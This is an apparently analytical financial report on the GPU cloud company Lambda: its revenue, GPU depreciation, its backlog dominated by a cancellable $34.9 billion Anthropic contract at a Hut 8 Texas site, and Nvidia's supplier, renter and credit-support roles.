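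| All of 2026 | over $1.5 billion expected | – | Lambda's own forecast, reported in August 2026 |

Forge Global names The Information as the source of the figures for the year to September 2025. The early 2025 estimate comes from Jan-Erik Asplund in *Lambda's IPO*, which dates it to March in one place and May in another.

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. If Lambda took in $700 million in 2025 and just over $250 million of it by June, it averaged about $75 million a month in the second half. But annualized revenue of $760 million in December is only about $63 million a month. Unless Lambda had unusually large hardware sales before it closed its hardware business in August, one of the two estimates is wrong. If 2025 revenue was nearer $600 million, the 2026 forecast means growth of about 150 percent, rather than the 114 percent Sacra calculates.

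The losses are also uneven. If Lambda lost $24 million in the first half of 2025 and $175 million in the year to September, it lost about $150 million in the other two quarters, on revenue of roughly $270 million. Charges for closing the hardware business could explain part of the larger loss, but no published breakdown confirms this. The first-half loss alone makes Lambda look closer to profit than the full-year loss does.

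#### Why a good gross margin can hide a loss

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. In the first half of 2025, Lambda had $250 million in revenue and a gross margin of about 50 percent, which left about $125 million. It still lost $24 million, so its other costs came to about $150 million. These would include interest, sales, engineering and administration.

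Direct costs may also include the GPUs themselves. Accountants spread the price of a chip over the years they expect it to be used, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) says this charge usually counts as a direct cost, which lowers gross margin. But Philpot describes the margin neocloud operators like to quote, often 55 to 65 percent, as revenue minus only power and maintenance. It is unclear which definition Lambda's figures are based on.

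The B200 on a $3.07 contract brings in $26,850 a year and costs $7,975 to run, so its gross margin before depreciation is 70 percent. Subtracting $11,250 for depreciation over six years and $3,850 for interest leaves a profit of $3,775, or 14 percent of revenue. If the chip is depreciated over four years instead, the annual charge rises to $16,875 and the chip loses $1,850 a year, though its gross margin is still 70 percent.

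Sacra puts Lambda's gross margin at 61 percent excluding its non-cloud business, which Lambda has since closed. Lambda's margin should therefore have improved since mid-2025, other things being equal. Asplund compares the 61 percent figure with 74 percent for CoreWeave and about 45 percent for Together AI, which rents most of its GPUs from others. There are no published figures for Lambda's profit or loss in 2026.

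#### The forecast for 2026

Lambda needs to grow very quickly to reach $1.5 billion in revenue in 2026. If its revenue rose steadily from December's annual rate of $760 million, that rate would have to reach about $2.2 billion by the end of the year. The forecast appeared in August, when more than half of the year was over, and much of the revenue presumably comes from contracts Lambda had already signed. But it can count that revenue only after the GPUs are running, so a late data center could push some of it into 2027.

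Lambda has missed a forecast before. Sacra reports that the company expected close to $600 million for 2024 and later told investors to expect about $400 million.

### How long does a GPU stay useful?

The six-year life in the first line of the break-even table is usual in the industry. Sean collected the depreciation periods for servers from large buyers' latest annual reports. Alphabet generally uses six years, as does CoreWeave, which used five until 2023. Meta uses five to five and a half years, and Microsoft two to six.

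On 1 January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of how long some of their equipment would last, in opposite directions. Amazon shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five because of the pace of development in AI, which reduced its profit for the year by $1.0 billion. Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which increased its profit by $2.59 billion. Neither change affected how much cash the companies had spent. The disagreement between two such experienced buyers suggests that these estimates depend heavily on judgment.

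#### The case for a shorter life

The best-known critic is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US mortgage market before 2008. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports his estimate that the industry could understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry argues that each one reduces what the previous chips can earn. He estimates that a GPU's economic life is two to three years, according to Philpot.

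In October 2026 Burry compared today's arguments for long-lived AI chips with those investors made during the 1960s computer boom, according to *Инвестор, предсказавший кризис 2008 года, сравнил ажиотаж вокруг Nvidia с «компьютерным пузырём»* (Darth Sahara, 2026). That period is relevant to Lambda because independent leasing companies bought IBM mainframes, spread the cost over up to ten years and rented them out for less than IBM did. Several took heavy losses after IBM introduced a better range in 1970.

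The performance of newer chips supports Burry's argument. Nishball and colleagues found that the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as much AI output per GPU as the best H100 setup, at a total cost only about 70 percent higher. EconoTimes put the B300, a close relative, at $10.85 an hour in November. At that price, an hour on an H100 would be worth at most about 64 cents to a customer who cared only about the cost of that output, but the market price was $2.95. The comparison covers one kind of work under favorable conditions, and many jobs would gain less. But it shows how far the price of an old chip could fall if customers could get all the new ones they wanted.

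#### The reply

The chips physically last longer than three years. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after Google says the chip launched. The 9 percent annual failure rate that some people cite comes from a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, but Meta was counting interruptions, most of which a restart fixes. At an American supercomputing center, staff replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. The H100 figure covers only 146 days, so it is weak evidence of how often older chips fail.

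Customers also still want older chips. Duprey quotes Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks GPU rents, saying that the price of some older models has risen as new ones arrive. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would stay tight at least through Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year. The rental prices are consistent with her statement, though Nvidia has an interest in persuading buyers that its chips keep their value.

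Those prices are evidence against the claim that a GPU is useful for only two or three years. An H100 bought in 2023 is now in its fourth year and rents for far more than the 40 cents an hour that Zeoli estimates it costs to run. A six-year-old A100 rents for at least two and a half times that estimate. We can't tell from the prices how much of this value comes from the shortage. Duprey and Dina both ask what will happen when supply catches up, and the fall in the H100's price between 2023 and 2025 gives some idea.

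Good rents don't settle the accounting question either. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that a company can spread the cost of its chips over too many years even if the old ones still work, and that even correct accounts do not prove the investment earned enough. Rent also differs from resale value, because a buyer pays for the rent it expects in future years. Few used AI chips are sold, and the evidence on their prices conflicts. IntuitionLabs describes an 85 percent fall in the price of used H100s, but this is true only of the cheapest ones, while Philpot reports that H100 servers cost much more than they did six months earlier.

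#### What this means for Lambda's accounts

Zeoli accepts a six-year life but criticizes spreading the chip's cost evenly across it. The $40,000 H100 earned most of its money early, but the even split charges $6,667 against earnings every year. That was 21 percent of the cash the chip earned in its first year and would be 56 percent in its sixth. As a result, profit looks high while the chips are new and shrinks later, even if nothing goes wrong.

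When a company is buying more GPUs each year at a fast rate, most of its chips are new, and its accounts look better than they will once purchases level off and old and new chips balance out. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 29 percent of the cash earned by a group of GPUs growing at 75 percent a year, and 40 percent if the group stops growing. Lambda hopes to more than double its revenue in 2026 and to list its shares in 2027, so fast growth would probably flatter the accounts in its prospectus.

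Lambda has not published the useful life it assumes for its GPUs. It must repay its 2026 loan in full by the end of 2030, so its lenders do not seem to count on a six-year life. Lambda says the repayment schedule follows both the customer's payments and the useful life of the GPUs. Shareholders would bear most of the risk that the chips earn little after 2030.

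## Who has signed the $50 billion of orders?

Anthropic signed about 70 percent of the orders, in a single contract worth $34.9 billion. In November 2026 it disclosed that it has the right to cancel the contract. Microsoft is the best-known of the other customers.

The $50 billion is Lambda's backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. Like the $15 billion figure for June, it comes from the letter to limited partners that Now Finance cites.

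### What backlog measures

Backlog rises when a customer signs and falls as the company delivers. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $600 million for GPUs over six years, starting next year. Lambda's backlog rises by $600 million at signing, even if Lambda has received no money and owns none of the GPUs. Once the GPUs are running, Lambda records $100 million of revenue a year, and the backlog shrinks by the same amount.

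The total excludes the cost of delivering the orders, so a contract adds the same amount to the backlog whether or not the chips will last long enough to make it profitable. Backlog also isn't adjusted for who owes the money or when it is due, so a dollar Microsoft owes next month counts the same as one a young company has promised for 2033.

Accounting rules don't define backlog, so each company chooses what to include. Lambda's prospectus should contain a stricter figure defined by those rules, called remaining performance obligations. If a customer can cancel without paying a substantial penalty, this figure normally covers only the period before the customer can do so. The audited figure could therefore be well below $50 billion even if every customer stays.

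### The contract with Anthropic

The Wall Street Journal reported on 31 August 2026 that the Anthropic contract was worth $35 billion. Lambda's backlog rose by the same amount between June and September, though both backlog figures are presumably rounded, so practically all of the growth came from Anthropic. Lambda may also have signed smaller contracts that replaced the services it delivered in those three months, which would have been worth about $375 million at its forecast rate for the year.

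At first the only evidence for the contract came from unnamed sources, one of whom told the news agency AFP that it would run for six years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. Anthropic has since confirmed the contract in its own IPO filings. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) gives the more precise figure of $34.9 billion, from an amendment Anthropic filed on 10 November. The six-year term and the size of the site still come only from press reports.

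### Who does what in Texas

Hut 8 is building the data center on its Beacon Point campus in Nueces County, on the Gulf Coast. The company supplies the building, power and cooling, and its tenant arranges for the computers. In May 2026, Hut 8 signed a 15-year lease for 352 megawatts (MW) of IT capacity, the power available to the computers. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) gives the rent as at least $9.8 billion and notes that Hut 8 declined to name the tenant, a "high-investment-grade company." In July, the same tenant leased another 352 MW for another $9.8 billion on nearly the same terms, according to The Tech Capital. Both leases are triple-net, meaning the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

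The Journal's sources said Nvidia holds the lease. 董's *英伟达当“红娘”，Anthropic与“AI云”Lamda达成350亿美元“算力协议* gives the fullest account of their version. Nvidia secured the space from Hut 8, and Lambda will fill it with Nvidia chips, run them and sell the computing to Anthropic. Lambda will pay Nvidia for access to the building, but nobody has published the amount.

Nvidia's role as intermediary is a form of credit support. A landlord that borrows billions to build wants a tenant whose rent its lenders can count on for 15 years. 董 writes that Anthropic lacked an investment-grade credit rating and that Nvidia's lease got around that problem. The lease also meant that Lambda didn't have to find its own building.

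Accounts differ on who holds the lease. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) names Lambda and describes Nvidia's agreement with Hut 8 as separate. Lambda is unlikely to hold the main lease, because Hut 8 describes the tenant as high-investment-grade and Lambda is a private company that lost about $175 million in the year to September 2025. Lambda may be meant to hold a second lease, from Nvidia. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보*, describes a chain in which Nvidia rents the site, Lambda operates it and Anthropic rents it in turn.

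It is also slightly unclear who buys the chips. Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* describes Lambda installing "Nvidia-purchased chips," which could mean that Nvidia pays for them. 董 writes that Lambda buys them from Nvidia, which is the usual arrangement for a neocloud. "Nvidia-purchased" is probably a loose way of describing that arrangement. If so, Lambda has to fund the equipment, which will cost far more than the building's rent.

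#### 350 or 700 megawatts?

정 puts the site at 700 MW, while Entrepreneur India and Outlook Business put it at about 350 MW. The larger figure matches Hut 8's two leases combined, and the smaller one matches either lease alone.

The price suggests that 350 MW is right. Spread over six years, $35 billion is about $5.8 billion a year, or $16.7 million per megawatt per year at 350 MW. In August Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a British neocloud, $45 billion over six years for Nvidia computing at a 460 MW site in West Virginia. That comes to $16.3 million per megawatt per year. If Lambda were supplying 700 MW, it would be charging about half as much per megawatt as Nscale for a similar service.

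The price per chip also points to 350 MW rather than 700 MW. Nobody has reported which chips Lambda will install, but if they drew as much power as the GB300 racks at its Mountain View site, 350 MW could power about 177,000 GPUs. The largest cluster Lambda was offering in August was close to that size, at more than 165,000 GPUs. Anthropic would pay about $3.75 per GPU per hour, somewhat above the contract prices of $2.88 to $3.25 that Kim gives for the older B200. At 700 MW the price would be about $1.88, well below the cost of owning and running even a fully rented B200.

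#### What the contract would do to Lambda's revenue

Anthropic would pay Lambda $5.8 billion a year, almost four times the $1.5 billion in revenue Lambda expects from all its customers in 2026.

Hut 8's rent on one lease averages $653 million a year, about 11 percent of Anthropic's payments. That is $155 a month per kilowatt, close to the $150 assumed in the earlier estimate of what a B200 costs to run. Lambda would have about $5.2 billion a year left for chips, electricity, staff and interest if Nvidia passes the space on at cost, and less if Nvidia adds a margin or takes a share of the revenue.

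### When the site opens

None of this money is likely to arrive in 2026. Particle.news' *Hut 8 Signs $9.8 Billion, 15-Year AI Data Center Lease in Texas* gives Hut 8's schedule for the first phase, with power arriving in early 2027 and the first data hall in the third quarter. The second phase's halls are due in the second quarter of 2028, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease*.

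Beacon Point is still under construction. Hut 8 (2026) closed a $4.25 billion sale of investment-grade notes for the project in June. The engineering company Jacobs is managing construction of the first phase under a contract that the law firm King & Spalding describes as worth several billion dollars. The grid connection depends on the local utility, AEP Texas, which has agreed to supply 1,000 MW.

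Which phase Anthropic will use is not public. 董 writes that Nvidia secured the capacity some weeks before the end of August, which fits the July lease, covering the second phase, better than the May one. If Anthropic is getting the second phase, Lambda might earn nothing from the contract before 2028. If it is getting the first, Lambda could start earning in late 2027, probably a little at a time as each hall opens. Either way, investors in a 2027 IPO would probably have to decide whether to buy before Lambda's largest contract had produced a full year of revenue.

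### The missed deadline

Anthropic has the right to cancel because Lambda missed a deadline, but it stated in the same filing that it had no present intention of doing so. 金融界 reports that Lambda failed to complete the data center by the agreed date, while the industry analyst Patience, writing on 19 November, describes the deadline as a lease deadline.

A lease deadline fits the other evidence better. Hut 8 does not expect to finish its first hall until the third quarter of 2027, so Lambda could hardly have promised Anthropic a completed building by November 2026, but it could well have promised to secure the space by then. Since Nvidia reportedly holds the lease with Hut 8, the missing document may be an agreement between Nvidia and Lambda. The timing would make sense, because 董 reports that Nvidia had recently paused some of the deals in which it supports neoclouds' credit. This is an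 inference that the exact terms could disprove.

If the problem is an unsigned lease, the companies could solve it quickly, and Lambda would lose little from the delay. A late building would be worse, since Lambda cannot speed up Hut 8's construction or the utility's work.

Until the site opens, Anthropic can threaten to leave and ask for a lower price if GPU rents fall, or keep the agreed price if they rise. Lambda seems to have no similar freedom, so the contract is worth less to Lambda than a firm one of the same size.

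Without the contract, Lambda's backlog would fall to about $15 billion, its level in June. Forge valued the company at $9 billion that month, compared with October's $14.5 billion. As Anthropic shareholders, Blackstone and Coatue may have known about the deadline before the public did. Lambda has not yet announced the round, and no report links this to the deadline.

Lambda's contract is not unusual for Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments that either side could end or that still depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. Lambda's contract fits that description. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of the total by the end of September 2027, which is consistent with a site that opens in late 2027 or 2028.

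### Who pays from the seventh year?

Hut 8's tenant must pay rent for 15 years, but Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Lambda for only six. That leaves up to nine years in which someone has to find another use for the building or pay for it while it sits empty.

The rent rises by 3 percent a year, so a 15-year lease worth $9.8 billion starts at about $527 million a year. With the same annual increases, rent over 30 years would total $25.1 billion, which matches the figure in Hut 8 (2026) for the first lease with all three five-year renewals. If Anthropic's six years began on the same day as the lease, the tenant would have paid $3.4 billion when those six years ended and would still owe $6.4 billion.

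If Nvidia is the tenant, it owes that money to Hut 8. Whether Lambda owes it to Nvidia depends on their agreement. If Lambda commits to the space for only the first six of the 15 years, Nvidia carries the risk for the last nine. If Lambda commits for all 15, it will need a new customer around 2034, when its chips will be six years old. It would then have to rent them out cheaply or raise money for new ones.

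The building may be the safest part of the arrangement. On 1 December 2026 Hut 8 signed an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models, at a site that already has about 200 MW of grid power. The terms in secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026) imply a first-year rent of about $1.54 million per megawatt of grid power. Beacon Point's rent starts at $1.05 million per megawatt and rises to only about $1.26 million by the seventh year. If rents stay at December's level, the holder of the Beacon Point lease could sublet the space at a profit. However, part of the difference is probably a premium for a site that already has power, and nobody knows what data center space will rent for in the 2030s.

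### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Kahn (2026) reports these figures from the company's prospectus in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If revenue stayed at that level, the payments to Lambda would take about 18 percent of a year's revenue.

Anthropic already spends most of its revenue on computing. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the half-year, and computing and infrastructure for research cost $9.7 billion. The total of $12.1 billion is 74 cents for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic could cut the research spending if money were short, but it would risk falling behind its competitors.

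Anthropic also has a great deal of new cash. It sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November, in an offering that raised about $81.3 billion, according to Patience. Some of this may have gone to existing shareholders, because the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for some of them to sell alongside the company. Anthropic gets nothing from those sales.

The commitments are much larger than either number. Patience puts them at roughly $895 billion in the amended filing, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Kahn's totals from the first filing, on 26 October, were at least $475 billion for cloud services and up to $750 billion including chip leases. The totals are hard to compare because they count different things, and some of the contracts may never take effect.

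A contract's headline value can include payments that either side could cancel, as in SpaceX's deal with Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). This comes to about $45 billion over three years, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that neither can give notice before January 2027.

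Other agreements are with much smaller suppliers. 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026) lists a $50 billion Anthropic agreement with the neocloud Fluidstack. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) reports a commitment of about $11.6 billion in the filings of Akamai, an internet services company that Anthropic's prospectus does not mention. Anthropic has also announced that it will spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, with up to 5,000 MW of new capacity.

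| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Conditions that are public |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | over $100 billion in ten years | – |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | – |
| SpaceX | about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | either side can leave on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion in six years | depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion, reportedly in six years | Anthropic may cancel |
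| Akamai | about $11.6 billion | – |
| Riot Platforms | $9.1 billion in 20 years | – |

Anthropic looks able to pay the $70 billion due over the next year. Even if revenue stayed at its first-half rate, the company would bring in about $33 billion over the year. Together with the IPO money, that would cover the $70 billion and leave roughly $44 billion for salaries and everything else, or less if existing shareholders received some of the proceeds.

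But Lambda needs Anthropic to pay from 2027 or 2028 until 2033 or 2034, and whether it can depends almost entirely on growth. The full $895 billion is about 27 years of revenue at the first-half rate. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth rate to fall. Most of its customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to deliver, which is less than two years of payments to Lambda.

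If Anthropic had to cut spending, it would not necessarily start with Lambda. The SpaceX agreements cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery, over six times as much as Lambda's, and Anthropic will soon be able to end them on three months' notice. But Anthropic could drop Lambda before the site opens without losing any computing its customers already use.

### Could Lambda rent the site to someone else?

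The usual reply to these worries is that computing capacity is scarce, so Lambda could find another customer. This seems right at present, judging by rents for older GPUs.

Anthropic's spending is good evidence of the shortage. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it expected to spend $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term computing because demand had exceeded its cheaper long-term capacity. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude reported that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent of those using ChatGPT. A company this short of computing has little reason to cancel 350 MW of it because a supplier was late with a lease.

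Hut 8's December lease also suggests that AI developers still want space. It is weaker evidence that Lambda could replace Anthropic as a customer, because the unnamed developer in the lease may be Anthropic. 董 reports that Hut 8 is already building other data centers for Anthropic that will use Google's chips.

If Anthropic canceled before Lambda had bought the chips, Lambda would lose a large order but little money. Another customer could take the space, or Nvidia could offer it to another neocloud. A default in 2030 would be far more damaging, since Lambda would then own perhaps 177,000 used GPUs and owe the debt on them. By the earlier estimates, a fully rented B200 breaks even at $2.63 an hour. If the Texas chips cost about the same to own and run, Lambda could charge about 30 percent less than Anthropic's $3.75 and still cover its costs. The spot price of an H100 fell by more than half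 between the summer of 2023 and early 2025.

A default would also be most likely when replacement customers were hardest to find. Anthropic would probably fail to pay because demand for AI had fallen short, and other developers would then need fewer chips too. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The suppliers use these commitments to finance construction. If Anthropic defaulted, many of them would be trying to rent out the same kind of space at the same time, competing with Lambda for the remaining customers.

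Few customers could use a 350 MW site on their own. Lambda could divide it among smaller customers, as it already does elsewhere, but this would take time, and interest on the chips would continue to accrue. The scarcity argument is therefore strong if Anthropic leaves for its own reasons, such as a better offer from a rival supplier, but much weaker in a general downturn.

### The other $15 billion

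Microsoft probably accounts for a good part of the remaining orders. In November 2025 Lambda announced a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, including GB300 systems, over several years. The agreement's exact value and length are not public. As a rough guide, 50,000 GPUs rented at $3 an hour each would bring in about $1.3 billion a year, or $6.6 billion over five years.

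At least one large customer has a strong credit rating. In August 2026 Lambda completed a loan to buy GPUs for a customer that Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, calls "an investment-grade offtaker," meaning that the customer has committed to take the capacity. The firm does not name the customer, but Microsoft would qualify. According to 董, Anthropic would not have qualified at the time.

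Lambda also has a contract with Hudson River Trading, a firm that trades in financial markets by computer. The contract's size does not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether it makes up much of the $15 billion. It would at least make Lambda less dependent on AI developers, since Hudson River's income comes from trading rather than from selling AI. Nvidia is also a customer and rents back some of the chips it has sold to Lambda.

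Even without Anthropic, the remaining $15 billion would be ten times the revenue Lambda expects for 2026, but Lambda could then be nearly as dependent on Microsoft as it now is on Anthropic. US accounting rules require a listed company to report the revenue from each customer that provides at least 10 percent of its total, though it need not name the customer. Lambda's prospectus should therefore show how concentrated its revenue is before any of the Texas money arrives.

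## What part does Nvidia play?

Nvidia sells chips to Lambda, owns some of Lambda's shares and rents computing back from it. Nvidia also reportedly holds the lease on the Texas site where Lambda will serve Anthropic. Critics call such arrangements circular because Nvidia's money or credit helps pay for Nvidia's chips. Whether that description is fair in Lambda's case depends on how much money moves in each direction and who ultimately pays.

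### Shareholder and supplier

Nvidia bought shares in Lambda's $480 million Series D in February 2025, but the size of its stake is not public. Nvidia and many other investors together bought about 19 percent of Lambda in that round. If Nvidia took a quarter of the round, it paid $120 million for 4.8 percent of the company. The later rounds would have reduced that to about 2.8 percent, worth roughly $520 million at the October price. US rules require a prospectus to list every shareholder with more than 5 percent and to describe the company's dealings with them, so Lambda's prospectus may disclose more about Nvidia.

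Far more money goes from Lambda to Nvidia, to pay for chips. That total isn't public either, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 that each generation of chips at a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, according to Peddie in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. At the same rate, Lambda's 352 megawatts in Texas would bring Nvidia $12 billion to $17 billion. Even if Nvidia had bought the whole Series D, those sales would be at least 25 times what it had paid.

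### The chips Nvidia rents back

In 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent 18,000 GPUs from Lambda for $1.5 billion over four years, according to Sacra's *Lambda hosts 18,000 GPUs for NVIDIA*. Nvidia's own researchers use them. Lambda buys the chips from Nvidia and then rents them back to it.

The rent averages $375 million a year, or $2.38 per GPU per hour if Nvidia rents all the chips for the full four years. The type of chip is not public. If each cost $40,000 including its share of the server and network, as in Zeoli's H100 example, Lambda spent about $720 million on the equipment, presumably most of it on Nvidia's products. The total rent over the four years would be about twice that, before running costs and interest.

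The contract was very large for Lambda, whose revenue in the year to September 2025 was just over $520 million. The Information reported in January 2026 that Nvidia had recently been Lambda's biggest customer. Nvidia's share of the business should now be shrinking. Nvidia's rent equals a quarter of the $1.5 billion in revenue Lambda expects for 2026, and would be about 5 percent of the total if Anthropic's $5.8 billion a year were added.

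Nvidia rents its own chips because it uses a great deal of computing itself, and GPUs need a building with power and cooling. Kress said that Nvidia's cloud agreements and data center leases support its chip design, its AI models and its software for self-driving cars. Hudson Labs reports that Nvidia's commitments to rent cloud computing had reached $29 billion by July 2026, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier. The Lambda agreement equals about 5 percent of the $29 billion, so it doesn't look like a favor to one company.

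Nvidia also has reasons to want companies like Lambda to succeed. Its largest customers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design their own AI chips. The State of AI, an industry publication, argues that whenever Nvidia moves a sale to an independent neocloud, it depends less on buyers that may become competitors. A four-year contract with Nvidia helps a neocloud grow because lenders trust Nvidia to pay, and Lambda has already borrowed against Nvidia's rent payments.

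Sacra reads the deal as a sign that demand for computing had exceeded even the largest buyers' own supply. That may be right, but a chipmaker trying to support a struggling customer could have signed the same contract.

### The credit program of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 Nvidia announced the AI Compute Partnership, a program through which it offers its credit to neoclouds more widely in return for a share of their revenue. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Pairs Revenue Sharing With Credit Support to Finance AI Cloud Buildouts* gives the date and names Kress as a co-author of the announcement.

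It is meant to help neoclouds that serve startups. These neoclouds may have plenty of customers but still be unable to borrow, because lenders doubt the startups will survive to pay. Nvidia wrote that for young AI companies, even long-term commitments had been "insufficient to unlock financing for compute."

Under the program, Nvidia promises to rent the capacity that a neocloud cannot sell. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) describes this as a take-or-pay commitment that guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue. Network World's *Nvidia’s next move?* reports that Nvidia receives a share of any revenue above that minimum, in addition to the price of the chips.

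Suppose Nvidia guarantees a neocloud $100 million a year and takes 20 percent of anything above that. If the neocloud sells $150 million of computing, Nvidia collects $10 million. If it sells only $60 million, Nvidia pays the missing $40 million and can use the idle GPUs. These numbers are invented, because Tom's Hardware reports that neither Nvidia nor its partners have disclosed how they split the revenue. Futuriom's *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?* (2026) points out that the guarantee lets the neocloud offer small customers shorter contracts.

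Nvidia named two of the first participants. It did not name Lambda. Sharon AI has a six-year agreement for 72 MW of new capacity in Australia, with up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs. Firmus, also Australian, is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, that it expects to reach 360 MW and up to 170,000 GPUs. According to 董's account of the Journal's reporting, it is unclear whether Lambda must share its Texas revenue with Nvidia.

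#### The reported pause

In late August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals, less than two months after announcing the program. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) gives the reasons, citing unnamed sources. Nvidia had told some neoclouds that they could rent the chips only to customers it approved, and it preferred several smaller AI companies to one large buyer. Some neoclouds objected to losing control over whom they served. Nvidia employees worried about how much power this gave the company and whether it would draw antitrust scrutiny.

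Nvidia denied the report. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the program "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand." Tom's Hardware notes in *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* that the Journal had described a pause in some deals rather than the end of the program. So both accounts could be true.

The Anthropic contract became public a few days later. It gives the capacity to one very large buyer, the opposite of what Nvidia reportedly wanted from the program. This suggests that Nvidia either negotiated the Texas arrangement separately or is willing to make exceptions for a customer as important as Anthropic.

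The program's current state is uncertain, and no published report says whether the paused deals have resumed. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company would remain selective about future financing.

Firmus has since shown that Nvidia's backing may do little to make public investors accept an IPO's price. Nvidia was both a shareholder in Firmus and its partner in the credit program. Firmus tried to raise up to $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, but withdrew the listing in October after failing to persuade enough global investors. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, reports that Nvidia was then discussing a further investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Such investments can replace some of the money that public investors refuse to provide.

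### How much support does Nvidia give?

Nvidia supports its customers in several ways, and the published totals cover different combinations of that support. Some of the amounts in the table may overlap, so adding them could count the same support twice.

| Kind of support | Amount | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | up to $118 billion, October 2026 | Nvidia pays only if a partner defaults |
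| Cloud agreements | $29 billion, July 2026 | Nvidia has agreed to rent computing |
| Shares in companies that buy its chips | $99 billion, reported in October 2026 | Nvidia gains or loses with their value |
| Investments in AI cloud companies | over $7 billion by July 2026 | Nvidia has paid, or agreed to pay, for a direct stake |

The guarantee figure comes from the financial commentary Nvidia filed with its latest quarterly results. Up to $105 billion of it is for the Ohio campus, which OpenAI will rent for 20 years and fill almost entirely with Nvidia equipment. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion. The guarantees take effect as the data centers become ready for use. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure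 then falls as OpenAI pays the rent.

Nvidia's other guarantees are much smaller but growing fast. The July total of $108.5 billion was made up of $105 billion for Ohio and $3.5 billion for the leases of certain AI cloud companies. If the Ohio limit has not changed, the other guarantees rose to about $13 billion in three months. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

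The $118 billion probably leaves out the Texas site, because if Nvidia is the tenant there, it owes the rent itself and isn't guaranteeing someone else's payments. Kress said in August that Nvidia had signed data center leases of about 15 years, starting in its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years, and expected to reassign them to third parties. The length and the dates match Hut 8's leases in Texas. If these are the same leases, Nvidia hopes to pass them on, perhaps to Lambda.

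In *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, The Information calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for companies that expand the market for its chips beyond the technology giants. The article's total includes $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, such as promises to rent computing. The title is slightly misleading, since nearly two-thirds of that sum is the guarantee for OpenAI's campus.

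### The charge of circular financing

The charge is that Nvidia helps to create the demand it reports. Suppose Nvidia buys one dollar's worth of new shares in Lambda:

1. Lambda spends the dollar on Nvidia's GPUs.
2. Nvidia reports a dollar of sales. Its gross margin is about 75 percent, so the chips cost it 25 cents and it reports 75 cents of gross profit.
3. Nvidia has its dollar back, less the 25 cents, and still owns the Lambda shares.
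4. Investors see higher sales and conclude that demand for AI chips is growing. Nvidia's share price rises, and it becomes easier for Lambda and its rivals to raise money for more chips.

So far, nobody outside the two companies has paid anything.

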